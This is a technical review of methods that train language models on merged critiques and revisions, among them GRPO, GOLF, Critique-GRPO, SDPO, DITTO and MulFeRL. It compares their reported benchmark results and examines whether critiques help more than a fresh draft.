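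When a user asks a new question, nobody knows which row of the table applies. Agreement among the candidates is the best available clue, but candidates can also agree because they share a mistake.

Finally, the reviser may mention the candidates in its answer, for example by telling a traveller "Candidate 4 is right about the last train" when the traveller hasn't seen any candidates. Such references can also distort an evaluation. Farmanfarmaian's scoring program originally took the first answer in each response, which might be one the reviser was only quoting. When two or more candidates were correct, the reviser appeared to score 16.1 points higher if it saw full solutions rather than just their answers. When the program scored the last answer instead, the advantage fell to 0.8 points.

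The usual remedy is an instruction such as "ONLY the final aggregated answer, with no extra commentary", which appears in a merging prompt in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026). Under the same prompt, the model must not add new facts, and if the candidates disagree on a claim and it can't resolve the disagreement, it must omit the claim or mark it as uncertain. Those rules limit invention, but they would also keep the night bus out of the airport answer. A simple search for words such as "candidate" and "the responses above" can catch most stray references before the answer reaches the user.

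## Training a model on revisions made from merged critiques

GOLF, the training method of Huang and colleagues, uses revised answers to train a model to write better first answers. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares the candidate answers to each prompt. GOLF mainly adds a way to learn from prompts on which every candidate fails, where GRPO has no successful answer to compare with the others.

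### What GRPO learns from a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a simpler version of an earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. The advantage of candidate i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_N)) / std(r₁, …, r_N)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of a candidate more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a candidate has the same advantage, so training discourages the correct steps of a failed proof along with the mistake.

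Huang and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), this division can give too much weight to uninformative groups. Suppose a judge scores four answers 6.0 and four answers 6.1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four scores of 2 and four of 8. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.05 for the first group and ±3 for the second.

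The table shows the advantages without the division for eight candidates with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Successes out of eight | Average reward | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success has a large advantage, which is useful because it shows the model something it seldom does. But when all eight candidates fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists this as a weakness of GRPO. The same happens when all eight succeed, but that matters less because the model can already do the task.

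*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Dropping the other groups avoids empty updates, but the model still learns nothing from the hardest prompts, where every sampled answer is wrong.

### How GOLF adds a success to a failed group

GOLF instead tries to produce a success with the help of critiques. For each prompt, it works as follows:

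1. The model writes eight candidates.
2. The critic gives each candidate a critique and a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The software pastes the failed candidates and their critiques into one merged prompt.
4. The same model writes eight revisions from the merged prompt, and the critic scores them.
5. If the average reward of the original candidates is below a threshold and at least one revision succeeded, the software picks a successful revision at random and puts it in place of a random failed candidate.
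6. The software calculates the advantages and updates the model.

The default threshold is 1/N, or 0.125 for eight candidates. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single success raises the average to 0.125, which is not below the threshold, so GOLF injects a revision only when every candidate has failed. The injected revision has an advantage of +0.875 and the seven remaining candidates have −0.125 each, as in the second row of the table. If the rule were "at or below" the threshold, GOLF would also inject a revision into groups with one success, which would then have two successes at +0.75 and six failures at −0.25.

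Injection doesn't help with a prompt if all eight revisions also fail, because the model then learns nothing from any of its 16 attempts.

### Learning from an answer written with help

The model wrote the injected revision after reading the failed candidates and their critiques. The aim of training is for it to write such an answer after reading only the user's prompt. Text that comes from a different source than the one under training is called off-policy, and it needs a correction for the difference. GOLF computes a ratio for each token of the revision:

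u = π_new(token | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | p_agg(x), earlier tokens)

The numerator is the probability that the model in training assigns to the token given the user's prompt, x. The denominator is the probability that the model assigned to the token when writing the revision from the merged prompt, p_agg(x). For an ordinary candidate, both probabilities use x alone as the prompt, so the ratio starts at 1.

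In the ten-reasons example, suppose the word "inequality" had a probability of 0.5 after the merged prompt, because a critique had mentioned it, and 0.005 after the user's prompt alone. Its ratio would be 0.005/0.5, or 0.01. The tokens with low ratios depended most on the feedback, so the model has the most to learn from them. But ordinary training weights each token by its ratio, so "inequality" would have 1% of the influence of a token that the model would have written anyway.

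GOLF therefore replaces u with a reshaped value:

f(u) = u / (u + 0.1)

f(u) is 0.091 for a ratio of 0.01 and 0.909 for a ratio of 1, so the two values differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The effect on learning is larger still, because learning depends on how quickly f(u) rises as the token becomes more likely. The gradient of the token's log probability is now weighted by 0.1u / (u + 0.1)² instead of u.

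| Ratio u | f(u) | Weight without reshaping | Weight with reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.083 |

With reshaping, "inequality" has as much influence as a token with a ratio of 1, and tokens with ratios between those two have the most. A token to which the model gives almost no probability without the feedback still has very little influence, with a weight of 0.001 at a ratio of 0.0001.

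GRPO normally stops rewarding a token once its ratio has risen a set amount above 1, which prevents sudden large changes. GOLF doesn't apply this limit to injected revisions. For a successful revision, the limit would have no effect anyway, because f(u) is always below 1 and so never reaches it.

The reshaping comes from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), which describes a method called LUFFY. LUFFY adds one expert solution to each group, whereas in GOLF the model writes the injected answer itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives some support for the constant of 0.1, which it used in its reproduction of LUFFY after comparing 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

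### Training the reviser as well

GOLF also trains the model to revise. The eight revisions form a second group with its own average, so if three of them succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure has an advantage of −0.375. Updates from this group change the same parameters as updates from the first group, and they make the model more likely to write a good answer when given the merged prompt.

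Huang and colleagues have two reasons for this. First, they found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at revising, even as its first answers improve. GOLF did better than GRPO on the revision test RefineBench. Second, a better reviser should produce successful revisions for more of the failed groups, which gives the model more to learn from.

Training this way takes more compute. The model writes 16 answers for each prompt instead of 8, half of them from a very long prompt, and the critic has to score all 16.

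### Results on open-ended prompts

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B on 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The critic was the judge with a reference answer described earlier. They compared GOLF with four other methods, all based on GRPO:

- Direct-Likert uses a judge's score from 1 to 10 as the reward.
- Pairwise-GRPO uses the same comparison with a reference answer as GOLF, but no critiques.
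- Rubric-as-Reward uses a score from 1 to 10 based on criteria written for each prompt.
- Critique-GRPO revises each failed candidate separately, using its own critique.

GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers on five benchmarks for chat, instruction following and creative writing. The table shows the average of six scores, because one benchmark has two.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
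|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Direct-Likert | 35.79 | 62.99 |
| Pairwise-GRPO | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Rubric-as-Reward | 40.11 | 67.08 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.92 | 66.96 |
| GOLF | 50.19 | 69.26 |

GOLF leads the best alternative by 9.27 points on Llama and 2.18 points on Qwen. Nearly half of the Llama lead comes from a single metric. The Qwen lead is probably the better guide to what a developer could expect from a stronger model. The Llama model scored higher in creative writing with Rubric-as-Reward than with GOLF, and on the first version of Arena-Hard the Qwen model scored lower with GOLF than with any of the other four methods.

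Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF is about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as Pairwise-GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, it matched Pairwise-GRPO's final score after 80 training steps. But this comparison counts steps, and GOLF samples twice as many answers per step, so it needs only about 10% fewer sampled answers. GOLF still scored higher when they doubled the number of candidates for Pairwise-GRPO.

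### Results on tasks with checkable answers

For mathematics, the model trained on 4,000 problems, and the critique of each failed attempt gave only the correct answer. For instruction following, it trained on 3,798 prompts with program-written feedback. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | GOLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.97 | 55.05 | 55.49 | 58.49 |
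| AIME 2025 | 19.60 | 38.02 | 37.86 | 41.65 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 61.32 | 78.61 | 77.58 | 80.74 |
| IFBench | 27.00 | 35.65 | 36.33 | 38.33 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 83.55 | 84.76 | 85.58 | 87.80 |

GOLF scored highest on all five tests, and did so again with the smaller Qwen-3-4B. Its leads are modest, and plain GRPO gives most of the improvement over the untrained model. On AIME 2024, GOLF beat GRPO by 3.4 points, which is about one more problem solved out of 30.

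With up to 128 attempts per problem on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the model trained with GOLF also solved more problems than both the GRPO-trained model and the untrained model. Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes without helping it solve new ones, but GOLF seems to do some of both.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests, GOLF scored 47.71 and GRPO scored about 44.1. SDPO, a method that learns from the same feedback without writing revisions, scored 47.51. The test has 131 problems, so GOLF's lead over SDPO is about a quarter of a problem.

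### When to inject, and whether to imitate instead

Huang and colleagues tested two changes to GOLF with the Llama model. In one, they injected the highest-scoring revision into every group, whether or not the candidates had failed. In the other, they trained the model to imitate the successful revisions by supervised fine-tuning, instead of giving them an advantage within a group. The averages here cover five scores.

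| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GOLF, injecting only into low-reward groups | 49.55 |
| GOLF, injecting into every group | 35.99 |
| GOLF, imitating the revisions | 36.14 |
| Pairwise-GRPO, with no revisions | 38.84 |

Both changes made GOLF worse than a method that uses no revisions. The way a developer uses the revisions therefore matters at least as much as having them. GOLF scored 13.6 points higher than constant injection and 13.4 points higher than imitation. Huang and colleagues report these gaps as 27.37% and 37.10%, which makes imitation look much worse than constant injection. The percentages differ because the first is relative to GOLF's score and the second to imitation's.

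Constant injection may hurt because it removes useful comparisons. Suppose seven of eight candidates succeed and an injected revision replaces the only failure. All eight advantages become zero, so the model learns nothing from a group it could have learned from. If four candidates succeed, replacing a failure with a successful revision lowers the advantage of the model's own successes from +0.5 to +0.375. If every revision fails, the highest-scoring one is also a failure, so injecting it doesn't add a success.

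Imitation has a different weakness, since it raises the probability of every token in the revision without comparing the revision with the model's own attempts. On WildBench, a test of open-ended conversation, imitation scored 34.62, slightly above GOLF's 34.42. But in creative writing it scored 44.41, well below the untrained model's 53.96. Huang and colleagues report only one imitation strength, so a weaker setting might have done less damage.

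### Critique-GRPO: one critique for each revision

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, the method closest to GOLF. It too acts on groups in which every candidate fails, and it uses a similar reshaping. The main difference is that its revision prompt contains only one failed candidate and its critique. The software then adds a few revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first, and keeps all the original candidates. With eight failures and one added success, the success has an advantage of +0.889 and each failure has −0.111.

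The experiments used three kinds of critique. The shortest is only a statement that the solution is wrong, another adds the correct answer, and the longest is a step-by-step evaluation by a language model. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without standard-deviation scaling | 42.66 | 64.46 |
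| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step evaluation | 47.08 | 68.26 |

Step-by-step critiques worked best, but critiques with no diagnosis produced over 40% of the gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from giving the model another attempt at problems it failed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the critiques on problems that a trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed in all four attempts. Revisions solved 7.05% of these problems when the model was told only that its answer was wrong, 6.88% when it also saw the correct answer, and 55.37% when it received step-by-step critiques. GOLF's critiques for mathematics contain only the correct answer. Critiques that better diagnose errors might therefore improve GOLF's results in mathematics, although a stronger model may make better use of the correct answer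 alone.

The critic didn't need to be large. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 47.98 when trained with critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained as a critic, compared with 47.08 with critiques from GPT-4o and 46.79 with critiques from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The average rose from 42.66 to 43.26 with critiques and one random revision, to 43.95 with better-chosen revisions, and to 47.08 with reshaping. Reshaping appears to contribute most, but it requires revisions to reshape. The average is also sensitive to small tests, since seven more correct answers on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 account for about 70% of the last increase.

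Their results agree with Huang and colleagues' on imitation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Base on successful revisions gave an average of 35.21, far below reinforcement learning without critiques. Fine-tuning on revisions worked better after GRPO had finished, raising the average from 41.18 to 43.15.

GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO is not a clean measure of what merging contributes, because GOLF also trains the model to revise.

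### SDPO: marking the original answer token by token

Writing revisions is expensive, and Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid it. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model reads the feedback and then recalculates the probability of each token in the answer it has already written. The model with the feedback acts as teacher to the same model without it. The advantage of a possible token is

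A = log [π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens)]

where f is the feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the code that extends the range to n had a probability of 0.8 before the feedback and 0.2 after it. Its advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.4. The function's name is just as likely with the feedback as without it, so its advantage is zero. GRPO would have given both the same advantage.

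SDPO also uses the group. If another candidate solved the problem, the teacher reads that solution as part of the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tested different kinds of feedback on programming problems with Qwen3-8B:

| What the teacher reads | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9 |
| A successful answer from the group | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, and the model's failed answer | 44.5 |

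Error messages and successful answers worked much better together than separately, but including the failed answer made results worse. Before training, 30.0% of the answers the teacher wrote with the failed answer in its prompt produced the same test output as that answer, compared with 10.1% of those it wrote without it. This is a concern for GOLF, which always gives its reviser failed answers, though several different failures may anchor the model less than a single one.

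In the full comparison on LiveCodeBench, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many sampled answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers scored 42.7%, which was slightly better than GRPO, unlike in the other experiments.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand feedback. Its lead over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. *DRIFT* (2026) also notes that SDPO has no useful guidance for hard problems without a successful attempt. This applies when successful answers are the only feedback, since SDPO can learn from error messages even when the whole group fails.

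### DITTO: a rewrite for every draft

Many open-ended tasks have no reward that marks an answer as simply right or wrong. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model called DITTO to imitate people, such as students with a particular misconception or two strangers bargaining. In one exchange, the model plays a seller who won't accept less than $17.30, and the buyer can offer only $16. The judge gives a score of 1 for reaching the goal and explains in writing that the seller never proposed an arrangement that could bridge the gap and was dismissive towards the buyer.

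In DITTO, the model writes a draft, receives feedback on it, and writes a second version using the prompt and the feedback. Eight drafts and eight rewrites form one group with a shared average, so a rewrite that improves on the drafts has a higher advantage. DITTO also trains on the rewrites separately as a revision task, as GOLF does, but it differs from GOLF in treating the rewrites as if the model had written them from the user's prompt alone. Their ratios therefore start at 1 and need no reshaping.

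DITTO averaged 0.726 across ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 for the untrained model. It beat GRPO on eight tasks. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.61, was on choosing the reply that a particular person would write. Sun and colleagues evaluated about 100 sampled cases per task, so differences of one or two points mean little. DITTO generates twice as many answers per prompt as GRPO with the same group size, which may explain some of its lead.

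A single reward can miss a specific failure. In the social tasks, the judge scores seven things, one of which is whether characters keep any secrets they have. Models trained with GRPO became worse at keeping secrets, while DITTO, whose feedback could mention a leak directly, did better.

DITTO adds rewrites to every group without the severe harm that a similar approach, constant injection, caused in GOLF. DITTO's rewards have many levels, so a group of good answers can still contain useful differences. DITTO also keeps all the original drafts.

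Sun and colleagues' results support training the reviser too. Without the separate training on rewrites, the gap between rewrites and drafts grew early in training and later shrank, which left the model less to learn from. Sun and colleagues also tested SDPO on the social tasks, where it collapsed on most measures, so its success with code evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of feedback.

### MulFeRL: one summary of the group's failures

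The methods above differ in their tasks and models, so their scores are hard to compare. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, ran several of these methods on the same 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o providing all the feedback. They did not include GOLF, but their own method, MulFeRL, also merges feedback from a group.

MulFeRL uses critiques only when all eight sampled answers fail. GPT-4o comments on small subgroups of the failures, then condenses the comments into one summary of the main problem and how to fix it. The model writes eight new answers with the summary in its context. This process can be repeated once. If some of the new answers succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures in the same group. If all eight succeed, GRPO would give them all zero advantage, so MulFeRL pairs them with the earlier failures and trains the model to prefer the successes.

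The table shows averages over eight tests. The models answered without feedback.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.16 | 50.34 |
| GRPO | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| SDPO | 38.83 | 61.51 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.83 | 63.65 |
| MulFeRL | 46.26 | 68.36 |

SDPO did about as well as GRPO, while the methods that write new answers did better. Li and colleagues suggest that SDPO may suppress the expressions of doubt and self-corrections that help a model reason, because a teacher given the feedback needs them less.

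MulFeRL's lead over Critique-GRPO is consistent with an advantage for merged feedback. But MulFeRL also can write up to 24 answers to a hard prompt, takes longer to train, and uses the extra comparison between successes and earlier failures. The lead doesn't depend on a strong critic. When the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the feedback instead of GPT-4o, MulFeRL still averaged 65.62, higher than Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o's critiques.

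## What several critiques add to one

GOLF and MulFeRL both scored higher than Critique-GRPO, which gives its reviser one failed candidate and one critique, but these methods differ in more than the number of critiques. Changing the feedback within one system shows its effect more clearly. Huang and colleagues did this twice, once without training the model and once during training.

### Revising 500 failed problems

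In a preliminary study, Huang and colleagues chose 500 mathematics problems that Qwen-3-8B had failed in all four attempts. The model then wrote four revisions for each problem under each of four feedback conditions. The critiques came from the 235-billion-parameter model that GOLF also uses as its judge for open-ended prompts.

| Feedback | Problems solved at least once, out of 500 | Correct revisions, out of 2,000 |
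|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Other failed attempts | 94 (18.80%) | 133 (6.65%) |
| A critique | 138 (27.60%) | 340 (17.00%) |
| Both | 152 (30.40%) | 351 (17.55%) |

The critique alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the other attempts solved 14 more problems and produced 11 more correct revisions.

Differences this small could be due to chance. If we treat the two conditions as separate samples, the gain of 2.8 percentage points in solved problems has a standard error of about 2.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of −2.8 to +8.4. The gain of 0.55 points in correct revisions has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points.

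Both conditions used the same problems, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires knowing how many problems the model solved under only one of the two conditions. Huang and colleagues do not report this. If the model solved 32 problems only with the extra attempts and 18 only without them, the difference would just pass the usual test of significance, but with 40 and 26 it would not.

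Huang and colleagues interpret the rise in correct revisions as a sign of more consistent solutions, not just more lucky guesses. But the average number of correct revisions per solved problem was slightly lower with both the critique and the other attempts (2.31 out of four) than with the critique alone (2.46). The other attempts may have helped the model solve a few more problems without making it more reliable on each one.

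The study also has no condition in which the model simply starts again. Fresh attempts should solve some of the 500 problems, because failing four times is partly bad luck. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row and a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four new attempts. It is therefore surprising that the model solved none of the 500 problems in the "incorrect" condition, and it may have been repeating its earlier mistakes. In Farmanfarmaian's tests, fresh attempts did better than revision when every visible candidate was wrong. Without a similar comparison here, it's unclear whether seeing the other failed attempts helped or just encouraged the model to try something different.

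The critic is about 30 times the size of the reviser, so some of the gain from critiques may come from the critic's greater knowledge. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the critic also saw the correct answers. Both possibilities matter most for the rise from 0 to 138 solved problems and less for the last 14, since the same critic wrote the critiques in both conditions.

It is also unclear whether the last condition included more than one critique. The description mentions other attempts and "external critiques", but not whether each of those attempts had its own critique. If only the current solution had one, the last step tests the value of seeing more candidates rather than more critiques.

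### Removing one kind of feedback in training

The training experiments do compare one critique with several. Huang and colleagues trained a version of GOLF in which the reviser saw a single attempt and its critique, and another in which it saw the failed attempts without critiques. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts:

| What the reviser saw in training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | WildBench | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative writing | Average |
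|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts and their critiques (full GOLF) | 69.67 | 34.42 | 25.03 | 66.21 | 48.83 |
| One attempt and its critique | 52.70 | 37.30 | 20.60 | 60.94 | 42.89 |
| Failed attempts only | 51.00 | 33.91 | 17.67 | 55.91 | 39.62 |

Removing the other attempts lowered the average by 12.2%, and removing the critiques lowered it by 18.9%. Huang and colleagues report an average of 50.19 for full GOLF in this comparison, but that figure covers six scores, while the averages for the two reduced versions cover four. Over the same four scores, full GOLF averages 48.83, which reproduces their percentages.

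About 70% of the advantage of several attempts with critiques over one comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, full GOLF leads by only 2.3 points. On WildBench, the version with one attempt and one critique beat full GOLF by 2.88 points. Huang and colleagues report one result for each version, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

These results also help explain GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO. Critique-GRPO averages 36.97 on the same four scores, 11.9 points below full GOLF. With a single critique, GOLF still leads by 5.9 points. About half of the lead therefore remains without merging, and probably comes from other differences, such as training the model to revise.

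For mathematics, the printed scores do not match the text. Huang and colleagues report that performance fell by 6.6% without the other attempts and 4.9% without the critiques. But Qwen-3-8B's average across the three tests is 60.29 with full GOLF, 58.46 with one attempt and its critique, and 58.15 without critiques. By these scores, removing the other attempts lowered performance by about 3.0% and removing the critiques lowered it by about 3.6%, which reverses the order reported in the text.

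The effect also varies by test. Removing the other attempts lowered the AIME 2024 score from 58.49 to 53.02, a drop of between one and two problems out of 30. On AMC 2023, it raised the score from 80.74 to 82.06, about half a problem out of 40. The critiques in mathematics are all identical, so this comparison measures only the value of seeing more attempts.

For instruction following, scores dropped less, by 2.0% without the other attempts and 3.6% without critiques. Both seem to help on average, but the evidence for critiques is a little more consistent, because removing them lowered the score on all nine tests, while removing the other attempts lowered it on seven.

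### Matching the number of sampled answers

GOLF's revisions double the number of sampled answers, which could by itself explain its better results. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama with Pairwise-GRPO, which uses no critiques or revisions, on 16 candidates per prompt instead of eight. Its average over five scores rose from 38.84 to 41.08, closing only 2.2 points of the 10.7-point gap to GOLF's 49.55.

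This is good evidence that the number of samples does not explain GOLF's lead. But the two methods may still differ in compute, because GOLF's revisions start from much longer prompts than the extra candidates in Pairwise-GRPO, and GOLF's judge also has to write the critiques. Huang and colleagues describe the comparison as matching training time, but they give no times or token counts.

Measurements from a different training method suggest how much the computation needed for critiques can vary. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model criticised its own answers in an average of 175 tokens, which took 6% of the time for each training step. When GPT-5 mini wrote the critiques, each one took about 3,000 tokens, including the critic's reasoning. Both critics criticised only 16 to 18 of the 128 answers in each step. GOLF's critic comments on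 every candidate, so it would write about seven times as many critiques for the same number of answers. Some of that computation is not extra, because Pairwise-GRPO also uses a judge to compare every answer with a reference.

The comparison tests GOLF as a whole against training without feedback. It doesn't show whether eight critiques are worth more than one.

### Separating critiques, candidates and computation

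When a developer moves from one critiqued candidate to eight, the reviser receives more critiques and more candidates in a longer prompt. The system also uses more compute to write the critiques. An improvement could come from the extra advice, a useful idea in another candidate, or the additional computation.

A clean test would vary the candidates and the critiques separately:

| | One critique | Eight critiques |
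|---|---|---|
| One visible candidate | One answer with one comment | One answer with eight different comments |
| Eight visible candidates | Eight answers, with a comment on one of them | Eight answers, with a comment on each |

GOLF's training experiment compares a reviser given one candidate and one critique with one given the whole group of candidates and several critiques, so it doesn't separate the effect of more critiques from the effect of more candidates. Comparing one critique with several while keeping the candidates fixed would isolate the value of the extra critiques, either for a reviser that sees the whole group or for one that sees a single candidate.

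The experimenter would use the same reviser, the same candidates and the same number of revisions throughout. In the bottom left cell, the software would choose at random which candidate gets the critique, and repeat the test with different choices. Otherwise, the result might depend on whether that critique happened to be good. In the airport example, the critique about the last train would be far more useful than the one about the fare.

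To spend the same amount on the critic in every condition, the system could always write all eight critiques and show the reviser only one in the single-critique condition. The reviser's prompts would still differ in length. To decide whether eight critiques are worth the money, a developer would also need to try writing only one, spend the savings on something else, perhaps extra revisions, and compare the final answers.

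The test would need around 4,000 problems per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points, like the one in the preliminary study, if each condition used an independent sample of problems. Using the same problems in every condition would reduce that number.

### The closest existing tests

No study from 2026 appears to have varied only the number of critiques. The closest test is from 2025, when Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *HelpSteer3*, trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write critiques and another to edit answers using them. They then increased different parts of the system from 2 to 16 and measured the results on Arena-Hard.

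| What increased | Score with 2 | Score with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with no critiques or edits | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Useful critiques of one answer | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits of one answer, using the same critiques | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| Answers, each with its own critiques and edit | 89.0 | 90.2 |

In every row except the one for critiques, a reward model chose the best of the resulting answers.

Going from 2 to 16 useful critiques raised the score by 2.0 points, but the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (85.5 to 88.7 and 87.5 to 90.3). Sampling more answers without any critiques raised the score by about as much, so this test doesn't show that extra critiques are a better use of computation.

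The quality of the critiques also changed with their number. Wang and colleagues noticed that many critiques described an answer without suggesting how to improve it. For the baseline, they chose up to three at random and estimated that about two were useful. For the larger sets, they generated up to 64 and favoured those with words such as "however", "improve" and "lack". Some of the gain could therefore come from better selection.

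Their experience also suggests a limit to how much one critic can add. At a single temperature, they found few new points after 16 critiques, so they had to vary the temperature to find more. Eight critiques of eight candidates might repeat each other less if the candidates differ enough.

Increasing both the number of answers and the number of critiques worked best, scoring 91.0 with eight answers and 16 useful critiques of each. Wang and colleagues estimate that this took about as many tokens as sampling 16 answers and choosing the best, which scored 88.5. This supports using part of a fixed token budget for critiques, but it does not show that each answer needed 16.

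More critics can even make the result worse. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a small model write science-fiction stories of about 300 words, review each other's drafts and revise their own. Three writers gave the best overall results, and adding more lowered all five of the judge's quality scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the feedback became diluted. But each new writer also brought another persona and another draft for the others to read, so the extra critiques may not have been the cause. The model had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might have handled the extra feedback better. Even with three writers, the method took about nine times as much computation as writing a single story.

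Two other studies increase the number of critics or critiques but do not merge the critiques for a revision. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), reviewers chose between a model's earlier and later answers when these disagreed. Three reviewers chose correctly in 62 of 119 cases, and five reviewers did so in 61. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a model wrote up to 16 critiques of a video caption, but each revision used only one of them, so the study tests the value of having more critiques to choose from.

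Some strong systems give the reviser several critiques, but of only one candidate at a time. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold medal threshold. When no proof passes its checks, the system selects up to 16 of the best proofs and writes a separate revision prompt for each, with up to eight critiques of that proof. This avoids the very long prompts that GOLF can produce.

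The same system shows why eight critiques may be much less useful than eight independent opinions. Its checking models overrated its proofs for two of the six problems, and the official graders gave those proofs only one point each. A separate jury of models also overrated them. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share, and more critiques from models with that blind spot would probably miss the same errors.

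## Whether the critique does the work or a second draft would do as well

Extra critiques are only useful if a critique improves an answer more than simply asking for another draft. Researchers have doubted that critiques do almost since Self-Refine appeared in 2023.

### The early doubt about self-correction

Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues (not the team that built GOLF) published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models revise their answers to reasoning problems, such as school mathematics questions, without any outside information about whether the answers were right. The revisions did not consistently improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues also found that prompting models to correct themselves had not generally been shown to work, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

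Almost every new system surveyed in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as a test run or a search result. Chen, Wang and Qu also discuss a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Revision improved the accuracy of the meaning less, and it moved the text towards the reviser's own way of writing. A second draft can therefore read better while keeping the first draft's mistakes.

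The early doubt was about critics with no more knowledge than the writer. It did not settle whether a trained critic, or one with outside information, does better than no critic.

### Controls for the content of a critique

A no-critique control shows what the reviser can do with the draft alone. But adding a critique also lengthens the prompt, implies that the draft has faults and may encourage larger changes. Any of these could affect the revision, whatever the critique advises. Kim and colleagues therefore added two more controls. One is a generic critique, identical for every draft, about improving correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. The other is a real critique of a different draft, which has the usual length and style but irrelevant advice. For the airport answer, it might be a critique about shortening the second verse of a poem.

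Qwen3-8B wrote the drafts and revised them under each condition. The drafts averaged 72.33 on WritingBench. The critic trained with TAISCORE wrote both the matched and mismatched critiques.

| Feedback to the reviser | Score of revisions | Gain over drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Critique of this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

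This is good evidence that the content of a critique can matter. Revisions made with general encouragement scored no higher than those made with no critique, while a critique of the right draft raised scores by 1.8 points over no critique. A critique of the wrong draft was probably slightly harmful. Those revisions scored 0.42 points lower than revisions made with no critique, and scores from repeated runs in the paper's main results had a standard deviation of only about 0.1. They still scored higher than the original drafts, so the reviser seems to have ignored most of the irrelevant advice.

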